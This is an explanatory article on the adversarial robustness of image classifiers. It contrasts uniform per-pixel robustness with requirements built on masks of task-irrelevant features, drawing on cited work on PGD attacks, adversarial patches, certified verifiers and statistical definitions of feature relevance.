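# Restricting a classifier's robustness to task-relevant features, and deciding which features are irrelevant

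## Robustness over every pixel and why it is questioned

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of categories, such as the ten digits or several hundred kinds of animal and household object. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose parameters (often millions of them) a training procedure adjusts until the outputs agree with the labels on a large set of example images. The input $x$ is a list of pixel values, here on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The output is a list of scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)$, one for each of $k$ categories, and the decision is the category with the highest score:

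$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{j} f_j(x).$$

Training lowers the loss, a number that is small when the correct category's score is well above the others and grows as the others overtake it.

A perturbation is a change $\delta$ to the input, so the classifier receives $x + \delta$ instead of $x$. It can be random, like the noise from a camera sensor, or chosen by an attacker. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the classifier gives a wrong answer. Such examples turned out to be easy to produce even against the most accurate networks, and much of robustness research tries to rule them out.

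### Uniform robustness

To rule them out, one first has to settle which perturbations count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attached a set of allowed perturbations to each image and concentrated on a very simple one: every pixel may change, but none by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$. A classifier is uniformly robust at $x$, with radius $\epsilon$, if its decision stays the same across that whole set:

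$$\hat{y}(x+\delta) = \hat{y}(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is the largest change it makes to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The $\ell_\infty$ ball around an image $x$ is the set of images within $\epsilon$ of $x$ by this measure. The ball is a rough approximation of the set of images that look the same as $x$ to a person, and Mądry and colleagues themselves left better approximations to future work.

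Nobody can check the definition by trying every perturbation. Even if each pixel could only go up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, a 64-by-64 image would have $2^{4096}$ variants. Researchers therefore search for a counterexample, and the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
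3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then look at the decision.

Writing $\Pi$ for the correction in step 4 and $L$ for the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on an image whose true label is $y$, one round is

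$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

PGD can show that a classifier is not robust, but it cannot prove robustness because the search may miss a perturbation that changes the decision. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and got similar final losses. This makes a much more damaging perturbation less likely but does not rule one out.

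Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. For each training image PGD looks for a perturbation that raises the loss, and the training step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The procedure approximates the problem

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and it classified 46% of the images correctly under the strongest attacks they ran.

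### The two-digit test

An experiment in *H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a training method of the same name, shows what this account of robustness lacks. Each 64-by-64 image has a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on the left, a second digit drawn at random on the right, and black padding. The label is the left digit, and the right digit has no bearing on it because the pairing is random.

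They trained a small standard network on these images with the usual loss, and it named the left digit correctly in 96.86% of test images. Then they ran PGD on the right digit only, with $\epsilon = 1.0$. At that radius a pixel can take any value from black to white, so the attacker can in principle draw anything on the right. Accuracy fell to 31.76%, even though the left digit was unchanged and a person doing the same task would still read it.

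The 31.76% accuracy was measured under one particular attack, and the true worst case may be lower. The PGD in the paper took ten steps of 0.0156, which together move a pixel by at most about 0.16, so any larger change has to come from the starting point. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the gap matters. Miklautz and colleagues attacked a block of background pixels in photographs of four kinds of animal. Against a standard network, PGD left 51.3% accuracy at $\epsilon = 128/255$ and 55.1% at $\epsilon = 255/255$. The true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with $\epsilon$, because the larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so PGD was searching the larger range less effectively. AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, reduced accuracy at 255/255 to 19.9%. For the two-digit network, a stronger attack would not change the conclusion, since a weak one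 was already enough to expose the dependence on the right digit.

The network was nearly always correct on the original test images, even though their irrelevant right half contained random digits. It failed when the attacker used a pattern fitted to the network's own gradients. Whether this failure matters in practice depends on which changes the classifier will encounter, and formal alternatives to uniform robustness begin by specifying those changes.

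### What a small radius leaves out

Making $\epsilon$ larger does not solve the two-digit case. The pixel-by-pixel average of any two images from different categories lies within 0.5 of both, because two values between 0 and 1 never differ by more than 1. A classifier that is uniformly robust at both images with radius 0.5 must therefore give the average the same answer as each of them, so it puts both in one category and gets at least one of them wrong. The radius has to stay small, and in practice it is very small. Miklautz and colleagues used 1/255 and 2/255 for attacks on the whole image in their animal photographs.

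A guarantee at such a radius gives no information about a replaced background, where most pixels change by far more. A classifier can even have this guarantee while depending only on the background. For example, a classifier could separate birds from bears by the average brightness of the top strip of the photograph, answering "bird" above 0.5. If the strip averages 0.8 in every bird picture (sky) and 0.2 in every bear picture (forest), then no change of less than 0.3 per pixel can alter any answer. This classifier is uniformly robust at a radius dozens of times larger than the ones just mentioned, but the animal's pixels don't affect its answer unless they fall in the top strip, so it can label a bear against the sky "bird".

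The definition uses the same $\epsilon$ for bird pixels and sky pixels, which is a problem because they need different limits. The bird needs a small $\epsilon$, since large changes there can turn it into something else, but a large $\epsilon$ would be better for the sky, or perhaps no limit at all.

Trained networks show some of the same tendency. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared twenty adversarially trained networks with standard ones on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad categories that includes versions with the backgrounds replaced. They measured how much accuracy drops when the new background comes from a random category instead of the object's own. Ten of the networks had trained against attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the square root of the summed squared pixel changes,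 and nine of these showed a larger drop than the standard networks. In the worst case they highlight, the drop was 18.9% of the accuracy on own-category backgrounds, against 9.7% for the standard network of the same design. Of the ten trained against the per-pixel limit of uniform robustness, only five showed a larger drop. On this evidence, training for uniform robustness does not reliably reduce dependence on the background and sometimes increases it, but it would be too much to claim that it generally increases it.

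Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of features with weights $\theta$. The attacker's best perturbation increases the size of the error by a fixed penalty, which is $\epsilon$ times $\sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}$ under the $\ell_2$ limit and $\epsilon$ times $\sum_i |\theta_i|$ under the per-pixel limit. Suppose that an object feature and a background feature always agree in the training data. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, using both features reduces the penalty, because a weight of 1 on the object feature alone gives $\sqrt{1} = 1$, while a weight of a half on each gives $\sqrt{0.25+0.25} \approx 0.71$. Under the per-pixel limit, the penalty stays the same because the absolute weights sum to 1 in both cases. However, using the background does reduce the per-pixel penalty if the background feature varies over a wider range than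 the object feature. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third on the background feature alone gives the same prediction, and the penalty also falls to a third. A bright sky against a dark forest is plausibly such a feature, because a perturbation large enough to spoil the fine detail of an animal barely affects it.

They also showed directly that dependence on an irrelevant feature can raise a robustness score. They tinted most CIFAR-10 images in five categories slightly red and most in the other five slightly green, then trained standard networks on them. The more consistent the tint, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the test images carried the same tints. They acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that a high score under uniform attacks does not guarantee that a network depends on task-relevant features.

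### Masks and shortcuts

A mask marks which parts of an image are irrelevant. It has one entry per pixel, 1 for irrelevant and 0 for relevant. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) uses this convention, with a person supplying a mask $m$ for each training image. Multiplying a perturbation $\delta$ by the mask, pixel by pixel, confines it to the irrelevant part of the image $x$. The classifier receives $x + \delta \odot m$, and pixels with $m_i = 0$ keep their values. The attack in the two-digit test has this form, with 1 on the right-hand digit and 0 elsewhere. Some datasets mark the relevant region instead, so their masks need to be reversed first.

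For photographs, the mask often comes from an outline of the object that the label names. The object's pixels are the foreground, and all other pixels are the background. Miklautz and colleagues built the masks for their animal photographs from outlines that came with the dataset. Setting the mask to 1 on the background means assuming that nothing outside the outline bears on the answer, which can be false.

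People usually draw up masks because they suspect a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but won't where the model is used. The most common medical example is the hospital tag on a chest X-ray, which Heo and colleagues say networks have exploited to diagnose pneumonia. The original study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), supports a slightly different claim.

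Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the test images from the first two institutions. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and more than 99.9% from NIH. Heat maps showed that it responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

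That is evidence about the hospital-naming network; Zech and colleagues did not show that the pneumonia network relied on the token. Their better evidence for a shortcut comes from resampling the data. When Mount Sinai and the NIH both had pneumonia rates of 5%, a newly trained network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on their images rose to 0.899 and the score on Indiana's fell to 0.641. The hospital now helped predict pneumonia, and the network used it in some form, though not necessarily through the token. The hospital-naming network divides each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough on their own to identify the source with 95% certainty. Each region's value draws on pixels from well outside it, so the count overstates how local the clues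 are. Masking the token would probably leave much of this shortcut in place.

### Relevant to the task, used by the model

These cases mix two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a feature is relevant, meaning that the correct answer depends on it. Moayeri and colleagues define this for their linear model by splitting the features into a core set and a spurious set, where the spurious features add no information about the answer once the core features are known. The second question is whether a particular trained model's output depends on the feature. If it does, the feature is used, whether or not it is relevant.

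Experiments on the model can show whether it uses a feature, at least for the changes the experimenter tries, but not whether the feature is relevant, which depends on the task and on how the data came about. In the two-digit test, relevance is known in advance because the experimenters paired the digits at random. The right digit therefore predicts nothing in the training data and is not even a shortcut, yet the network's output still depends on it. In the X-ray case, the hospital does predict pneumonia in the pooled data, and only knowledge from outside the images can establish that the token is not a sign of disease. Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own method, which cannot separate an object from its surroundings without outside knowledge if the object always appears in the same surroundings.

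This distinction matters when drawing a mask, because a map of the pixels that most influenced a network shows what the network used, whether or not it is relevant to the task. If the network depends on the hospital token, a mask based on that map will mark the token as relevant and protect a feature it should have exposed.

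## Stating which changes the classifier must withstand

A mask divides an image into relevant and irrelevant pixels, but it does not specify how much each group may change while the classifier must keep its answer. The same mask can be used to state three different requirements. They are easy to confuse because each requires the answer to stay the same while some pixels change, but a classifier can meet two of them and fail the other.

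### Three requirements built on one mask

In the formulas below, the mask $m$ is again 1 on irrelevant pixels, and all $n$ pixel values are between 0 and 1 before and after the change.

Invariance to irrelevant features means that the irrelevant pixels can take any values at all without affecting the decision, as long as the relevant pixels stay as they are:

$$\hat{y}(x+\delta\odot m)=\hat{y}(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }x+\delta\odot m\in[0,1]^n.$$

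The two-digit network failed this requirement when PGD changed the right-hand digit. Heo and colleagues train with a bounded version of the requirement, penalising the highest loss that an attacker can cause by changing each masked pixel by at most $\kappa$. With $\kappa=1$, the attacker can put anything in the irrelevant region. The requirement does not cover changes to the relevant pixels, so a classifier could ignore the background and still change its answer when one pixel of the bird gets slightly darker.

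Robustness in relevant features reverses the mask and keeps the small limit $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{y}(x+\delta\odot(1-m))=\hat{y}(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

This covers sensor noise or a faint attack on the object itself. It leaves the irrelevant pixels unchanged, so it doesn't test what happens when they change. A classifier that never uses the relevant pixels passes for any $\epsilon$.

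Combined robustness lets all pixels change at once and gives each pixel its own limit $\epsilon_i$:

$$\hat{y}(x+\delta)=\hat{y}(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }|\delta_i|\le\epsilon_i\text{ for all }i.$$

The natural choice is a small limit $\epsilon_i$ on changes to relevant pixels and $\epsilon_i=1$ for irrelevant ones. Two earlier notions are special cases: invariance to irrelevant features sets the limit to 0 on relevant pixels, and robustness in relevant features sets it to 0 on irrelevant pixels. Using the same limit for every pixel gives uniform robustness.

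A classifier with combined robustness at $x$ also meets the other requirements there, because the changes it withstands include all the changes they cover. Meeting the other requirements at $x$ does not guarantee combined robustness, however. For example, an attacker might change the relevant pixels slightly and then rewrite the background. Robustness in relevant features covers the slight change, but invariance at $x$ covers a rewritten background only if the relevant pixels are unchanged. Combined robustness requires that invariance at every image the slight change can produce.

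A classifier can meet all of these robustness requirements and still be useless. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the extreme example of a classifier that gives every image the same output. No perturbation can change its decision, so any robustness score should be reported with an accuracy score.

### A worked example with four features

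Take a classifier with four input features between 0 and 1 and the score

$$s=2a+b+0.5c-0.5d.$$

The input $(0.6,\,0.4,\,0.2,\,0.1)$ has the score $s = 1.2+0.4+0.1-0.05=1.65$, and it keeps its class as long as $s$ is positive. We assume that the correct answer depends only on $a$ and $b$, so $c$ and $d$ are irrelevant, but the classifier uses them. An attacker can lower the score by reducing $a$, $b$ and $c$ and raising $d$.

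| Permitted changes | Worst input $(a,b,c,d)$ | Score | Class kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.65 | yes |
| All four by up to 0.4 (uniform robustness) | (0.2, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0.15 | yes |
| Only $a$ and $b$, by up to 0.4 (robustness in relevant features) | (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.45 | yes |
| Only $c$ and $d$, without limit (invariance to irrelevant features) | (0.6, 0.4, 0, 1) | 1.10 | yes |
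| $a$ and $b$ by up to 0.4, $c$ and $d$ without limit (combined robustness) | (0.2, 0, 0, 1) | −0.10 | no |

The input passes every test except the combined one. Changing $a$ and $b$ lowers the score by 1.20, and changing $c$ and $d$ lowers it by 0.55. Neither change alone exceeds the margin of 1.65, but together they lower the score by 1.75. The uniform test misses the failure because it stops $d$ at 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.15. Moving $d$ the rest of the way to 1 lowers the score by another 0.25. In a linear score the two reductions add up, but in a neural network they may not, so testing the two groups of pixels separately does not show what happens when both change.

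If the classifier drops $c$ and $d$ and uses $2a+b$, the original input's score falls slightly, to 1.60, but the worst-case score under the combined limits is now 0.40, so the predicted class stays the same.

Robustness in relevant features gives no security on its own, because an attacker can change the background instead of the object. If the weight on $d$ in the example is $-2$ instead of $-0.5$, the score is 1.50. It stays at 0.30 or above when $a$ and $b$ move by up to 0.4, so the classifier still passes that test. But an attacker who leaves $a$, $b$ and $c$ alone and sets $d$ to 1 gets a score of $-0.30$.

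### Patches placed away from the object

Experiments with adversarial patches show that this happens in trained networks. An adversarial patch is a small square of the image that the attacker fills with a pattern of any strength. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) attacked Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their patch covered about 2% of the image (42 by 42 pixels out of 299 by 299). They placed it near the corners, where it was least likely to cover the main object.

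They fitted each patch by gradient steps that raised the score of a chosen wrong category and lowered the score of the current highest-scoring category. To make the patch work on many photographs, they changed its position at each step and used a different image from a set of 100 training images. They made patches for 14 wrong categories and pasted each into the bottom right corner of 100 new images. With pixel values in the normal range, the network's output was the chosen wrong category in 74.1% of cases and differed from its original answer in 78.9%.

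Karmon and colleagues also tried patches with values outside the normal range, which they compare to shining a bright torch into someone's eye. These scored higher on the same two measures, at 89% and 100%. Only the results for patches within the normal range count against invariance to irrelevant features as defined above, because the definition requires every pixel to be between 0 and 1.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) controlled the patch's position more strictly in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. They attacked YOLOv2, an object detector that draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. Their patch was a square in the top left corner that covered less than 6% of the image. For each of the 20 categories in the PASCAL VOC photographs, they kept only the images where no object of that category overlapped the patch, and they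 fitted the patch to make the detector miss that category.

They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. Averaged over the categories, it fell from 76.04% to 55.42%. It stayed at about 76% with a white square, random noise or an unrelated object in the same corner, so covering the corner did not cause the drop. The effect varied a lot between categories. Average precision fell from 75.05% to 40.89% for aeroplanes, but only from 76.32% to 71.27% for dining tables.

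Saha and colleagues fitted each of these patches to a single photograph. They also fitted one patch per category on half of the images and tested it on the other half, where average precision fell from 76.85% to 56.24%. On street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, a patch of this kind reduced precision for cars from 59.0% to 31.8% and for people from 51.7% to 34.2%. They argue that an attacker could print a patch and stick it on a wall or a billboard, which is much easier than slightly changing every pixel a camera records, but they tested only patches pasted into image files.

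Saha and colleagues also trained a detector whose last layers could not combine information from neighbouring positions. The patch had no effect on this detector, whose average precision was 59.55% without the patch and 59.57% with it. This is good evidence that the attack depends on the detector's use of distant parts of the scene. The restriction lowered precision on unaltered images by about 17 points. They expected the smaller filters to reduce the network's capacity too, so this loss does not measure how much the surroundings help.

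A patch in one corner tests only a small part of the irrelevant region. If it changes the classifier's answer, the classifier is not invariant to irrelevant features. If it doesn't, a larger patch or one placed elsewhere might still change the answer.

### Permitted changes that alter the correct answer

All the requirements so far penalise a classifier for changing its answer. A classifier can also make the opposite mistake by keeping its answer when the correct one has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes both mistakes using an oracle, a source of correct labels such as a person looking at the image. The paper calls a perturbation semantic if it changes the oracle's label and nuisance if it does not.

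The distinction between nuisance and semantic perturbations applies to changes, whereas a mask applies to pixels. The strokes of a handwritten digit are relevant, but darkening them slightly is a nuisance perturbation, while erasing one may be a semantic perturbation. Requiring robustness to a set of changes always assumes that they are all nuisance perturbations. If some are semantic, a classifier can only meet the requirement by giving wrong answers.

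Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a digit classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5. Most perturbations do not push a pixel across that threshold, so the classifier scores well against uniform attacks. But an image that a person reads as a 1 and another they read as a 4 can become identical after this step, so the classifier has to treat them as the same digit.

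Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the problem with human labellers. Their attack on a handwritten digit from MNIST does not use the classifier at all:

1. Take a test image and look through the training images of other digits.
2. Rotate and shift these slightly, and pick the one that comes closest to the test image.
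3. Change the test image to look more like it, moving no pixel by more than $\epsilon$.

The researchers made 100 altered images automatically for each $\epsilon$, and one of them also edited 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The automatic method succeeded on 21% of images at $\epsilon=0.3$ and 37% at $\epsilon=0.4$, while hand editing succeeded on 88% at $\epsilon=0.4$. The labellers were reliable, since they all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

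They then tested a network with a certified bound, a mathematical guarantee on how far its output can move under a stated set of perturbations. For at least 87% of test digits, this network was guaranteed to give the dataset's label under every change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic examples at 0.4, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the people's label only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited digits, it matched the people's label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, and the network kept its answers as guaranteed, but the changes to the digits had made many of those answers wrong. A radius of 0.4 is not far below 0.5, at which the average of two different digits is within the allowed change from both.

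Networks without such training made fewer of these mistakes. On the successful automatic examples at $\epsilon=0.3$, a standard network agreed with the people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that radius never did. The sample is small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks at a range of radii. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with the people, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the standard one.

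The experiments use only MNIST because no other image dataset had networks that were robust at large radii. For photographs, the paper cites earlier work in which a change of 16/255 per pixel made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Both are ImageNet categories, so even a fairly small uniform limit can allow a change of label if the pattern covers the whole picture.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance aligned with the oracle is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A distance is aligned if every image with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. With such a distance, one could classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example and copying its label. Limits for individual pixels also define a distance, namely the largest change to any pixel relative to that pixel's limit. So although well-chosen limits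 can fit the task better than a single $\epsilon$, there is no reason to expect a perfect fit.

A simplified model in the same paper shows how much the choice can matter. The feature $x_1$ is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, and its sign is the correct label. The feature $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but in the collected data it nearly always agrees with the label because whoever cleaned the data removed the unusual cases. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ is uniformly robust at radius 0.99, since no change of that size can flip the sign of $x_2$, while a classifier that uses $x_1$ fails as soon as the radius passes 0.5. A uniform test at a large radius therefore favours the classifier that depends on the irrelevant feature.

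Setting a separate limit for each feature reverses the ranking of the two classifiers. If $x_2$ may take any value and $x_1$ may move by up to 0.4, the classifier based on $x_2$ fails and the one based on $x_1$ passes.

Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) found this behaviour in trained networks. They added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.80% of the test images, which lacked the pixel. Because the network depended on the irrelevant pixel, it was insensitive to much of the digit. Reducing dependence on irrelevant features can therefore also correct excessive invariance to relevant ones.

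Letting irrelevant pixels change without limit also carries a risk, because a classifier that withstands every change in the background must ignore a second animal painted there. Ignoring it is correct if the task is to name the animal inside the outline, but not if the task is to name any animal in the picture, because the second animal then changes the correct answer.

### Formal versions and the programs that check them

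In the four-feature example, the worst case is easy to find by hand. A neural network requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change alters the decision. Unlike PGD, a verifier can give such a proof, but it may run out of time or fail to reach a conclusion. Verifiers differ in how they describe the permitted changes, and several of these descriptions come close to combined robustness.

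#### Features as groups of pixels

In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) divide the pixels into non-overlapping groups, which they call features, and study two quantities. The maximum safe radius is the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example. In the four-feature example, this radius is 0.46 when distance is measured by the largest change to any feature, because the score reaches 0 when every feature changes by that amount. Feature robustness concerns how well restricting the attacker to certain features can prevent an adversarial example.

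They express both quantities as a turn-based game. Player I selects a feature, and Player II changes the pixels within it, trying to reach an adversarial example with the smallest total change. The result is the maximum safe radius if Player I cooperates, and a measure of feature robustness if Player I competes. If the features in the example are the pairs $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, a competing Player I can offer $\{c,d\}$ every time. This keeps the score at or above 1.10, so Player II never succeeds.

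Wu and colleagues turn this into a finite problem by using the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change. If the output is safe by a large enough margin at each point of a fine grid, it is also safe between the points. The number of possible games is still enormous, so their program computes upper and lower bounds on the answer and keeps improving both as it runs.

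Feature robustness differs from invariance to irrelevant features because Player I may choose whichever groups frustrate the attacker, whether or not they are relevant to the task. In the experiments, the groups come from either the network's own saliency, a score for how strongly each pixel influences the output, or SIFT, a standard method for finding distinctive points in an image. Neither method uses information about which pixels the correct answer depends on. Testing a task-based requirement would require supplying the groups from a mask.

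#### A separate limit for each pixel

*On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) presents a method for certifying a separate limit on how much each input feature can change. The method finds the limits itself by searching for the set that encloses the largest volume in which the decision provably stays the same. These regions are larger than those certified with a single limit for all features, and they are larger for robust models than for other models.

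In the four-feature example, ignoring the bounds at 0 and 1 for simplicity, the score stays positive as long as $2\epsilon_a+\epsilon_b+0.5\epsilon_c+0.5\epsilon_d$ is below 1.65. A single limit for all four features can be anything below 0.4125. If each feature can have its own limit, the volume is largest when the four terms of the sum have equal shares of the 1.65. The limits are then about 0.21 for $a$, 0.41 for $b$ and 0.83 for $c$ and $d$, and the volume is twice what a single limit allows.

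The irrelevant features get the widest limits here only because their weights are small. If the classifier depended heavily on $d$, the method would give $d$ a narrow limit. Limits found this way reflect how much the model uses each feature. For combined robustness, the limits must come from the task, and the verifier must then check whether the model can meet them.

*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) applies non-uniform limits in both training and certification. One test, on spam detection, uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, small changes to the input provably cannot change that answer. The noise usually has the same strength in every feature, but the paper varies it between features. For a network trained with uniform limits, the share of samples certified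 rose from 50.96% with uniform noise to 66.45% with the best non-uniform noise. Networks trained with non-uniform limits did better under every type of noise.

#### Limits on which pixels may change

A patch or a few damaged pixels can change a small part of the image completely. *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) verifies networks against an attacker who may give new values to at most $t$ pixels. Its definition lets the attacker choose these pixels only from a set $K$. If $K$ is the irrelevant region, this is a limited form of invariance to irrelevant features, and it becomes the full requirement when $t$ equals the number of pixels in $K$.

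The attacker can choose any $t$ pixels, but most verifiers require a fixed range for each pixel. The simplest way to meet this requirement is to let every pixel in $K$ change at once, which is far too pessimistic. In the four-feature example with $t=1$, the attacker's best move is to set $a$ to 0, which leaves a score of 0.45, so the class is safe. If all four features can change at once, the score falls to $-0.50$ and the proof fails.

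Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found that the worst case of a linear score under this attack can be computed exactly by adding up the $t$ largest amounts of harm that individual pixels can do. A verifier that approximates the network by linear functions can use this calculation on each of them. Doing so made CoVerD, the leading verifier for such attacks, 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests. These tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of small clothing images, and the attacker could choose from all pixels. They do not show how well the method works when $K$ is a background region and $t$ is large.

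#### Properties of the whole image

Some irrelevant features have no location. Overall brightness usually has no bearing on which animal a photograph shows, but changing it alters every pixel, including the animal's. A mask therefore can't mark brightness as irrelevant. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, describe such a feature by a function $f(x,\delta)$ that changes image $x$ by an amount $\delta$, with $f(x,0)=x$. The classifier must keep its answer on the whole set

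$$\{f(x,\delta)\;:\;0\le\delta\le\bar{\delta}\}.$$

For several features, such as brightness and contrast together, the functions apply one after another, each with its own maximum.

In this set the pixels change together, and a verifier that treats them as independent raises false alarms. Suppose all four features in the example brighten or darken together by up to 0.5, stopping at 0 and 1. The worst case is the darkest version, $(0.1,\,0,\,0,\,0)$, with a score of 0.20, so the class does not change. If each feature can move by 0.5 independently, the attacker can darken $a$, $b$ and $c$ while brightening $d$, which lowers the score to $-0.10$, but no change in brightness produces that input.

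Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's program, VeeP, splits the range of $\delta$ into short intervals and passes each one to an existing verifier. It chooses the length of each new interval based on the speed and success of earlier steps. They tested it on changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, with networks for small images and for ImageNet photographs. Within a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP verified on average at least 96% of the largest range that could be certified, in 29 minutes. Splitting the range into equal parts reached 73% in 62 minutes.

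The same notation can describe rotation, with $\delta$ as the angle. The maximum $\bar{\delta}$ must then depend on the task, because a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.

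## Deciding from the task which features are relevant

Every requirement in the previous section starts from a mask or list of irrelevant features, which someone has to create. Researchers define a relevant feature in three main ways: it helps predict the label, it is causally connected to the label, or people regard it as part of the object that the label names. All three definitions make the right-hand digit in the two-digit test irrelevant, but they differ on duplicated evidence, hospital tokens and patterns too faint to see.

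### Relevance as information about the label

The statistical definition needs only the probabilities with which features and labels occur together. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, distinguish two degrees of relevance. A feature $x_i$ is strongly relevant if it adds information about the label $y$ even when all the other features, $x_{-i}$, are available. For some values that can occur,

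$$p(y\mid x_i,x_{-i})\neq p(y\mid x_{-i}).$$

A feature is weakly relevant if it fails this test but adds information to some smaller set $S$ of the other features:

$$p(y\mid x_i,x_S)\neq p(y\mid x_S).$$

A feature that is neither strongly nor weakly relevant is irrelevant, and it can never improve a prediction.

Two examples show why one degree of relevance is not enough. Suppose that a feature matches a yes-or-no label 90% of the time and that a second feature is an exact copy of it. Both are weakly relevant, because either one alone raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 90%, but neither is strongly relevant, because it adds nothing once the other is available. Suppose instead that the label is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, so it is "yes" when exactly one of them lands heads. Knowing one flip leaves the chance of a correct guess at 50%, while the two together determine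 the label. Both flips are therefore strongly relevant, but testing one feature at a time would discard them.

John and colleagues' example combines the two cases. The label is the exclusive-or of features 1 and 2, feature 4 is always the opposite of feature 2, and feature 5 is always the opposite of feature 3. They applied four single-degree definitions of relevance to it. Under one, a feature is relevant if it alone changes the probability of the label, and no feature qualifies. Under another, a feature is relevant if it gives any information about the label and the other features taken together, and all five qualify. Under the remaining two, only feature 1 is relevant, although working out the label also requires feature 2 or feature 4. With two degrees of relevance, feature 1 is strongly relevant, features 2 and 4 are weakly relevant, and features 3 and 5 are irrelevant.

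Neighbouring pixels in an image usually have similar values, so hardly any single pixel is strongly relevant. A mask that marked all the rest as irrelevant would cover most of the object. If two pixels carry the same evidence, marking one as irrelevant is harmless, but marking both removes that evidence. Relevance therefore has to be decided for sets of pixels, not one pixel at a time.

A model shouldn't always use a feature that is relevant in this sense. In another of John and colleagues' examples, four features determine the label exactly and a fifth matches it 75% of the time. The fifth is weakly relevant, but standard programs for building decision trees split on it first and produced less accurate trees. Dropping features one at a time in search of a better set reduced the error from 18.8% to 0%. They also describe a program that looks for the smallest set of features sufficient to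 determine the label in the training data. Given medical records that include social security numbers, it would select only the number, which identifies every patient in the data but would be useless for new patients.

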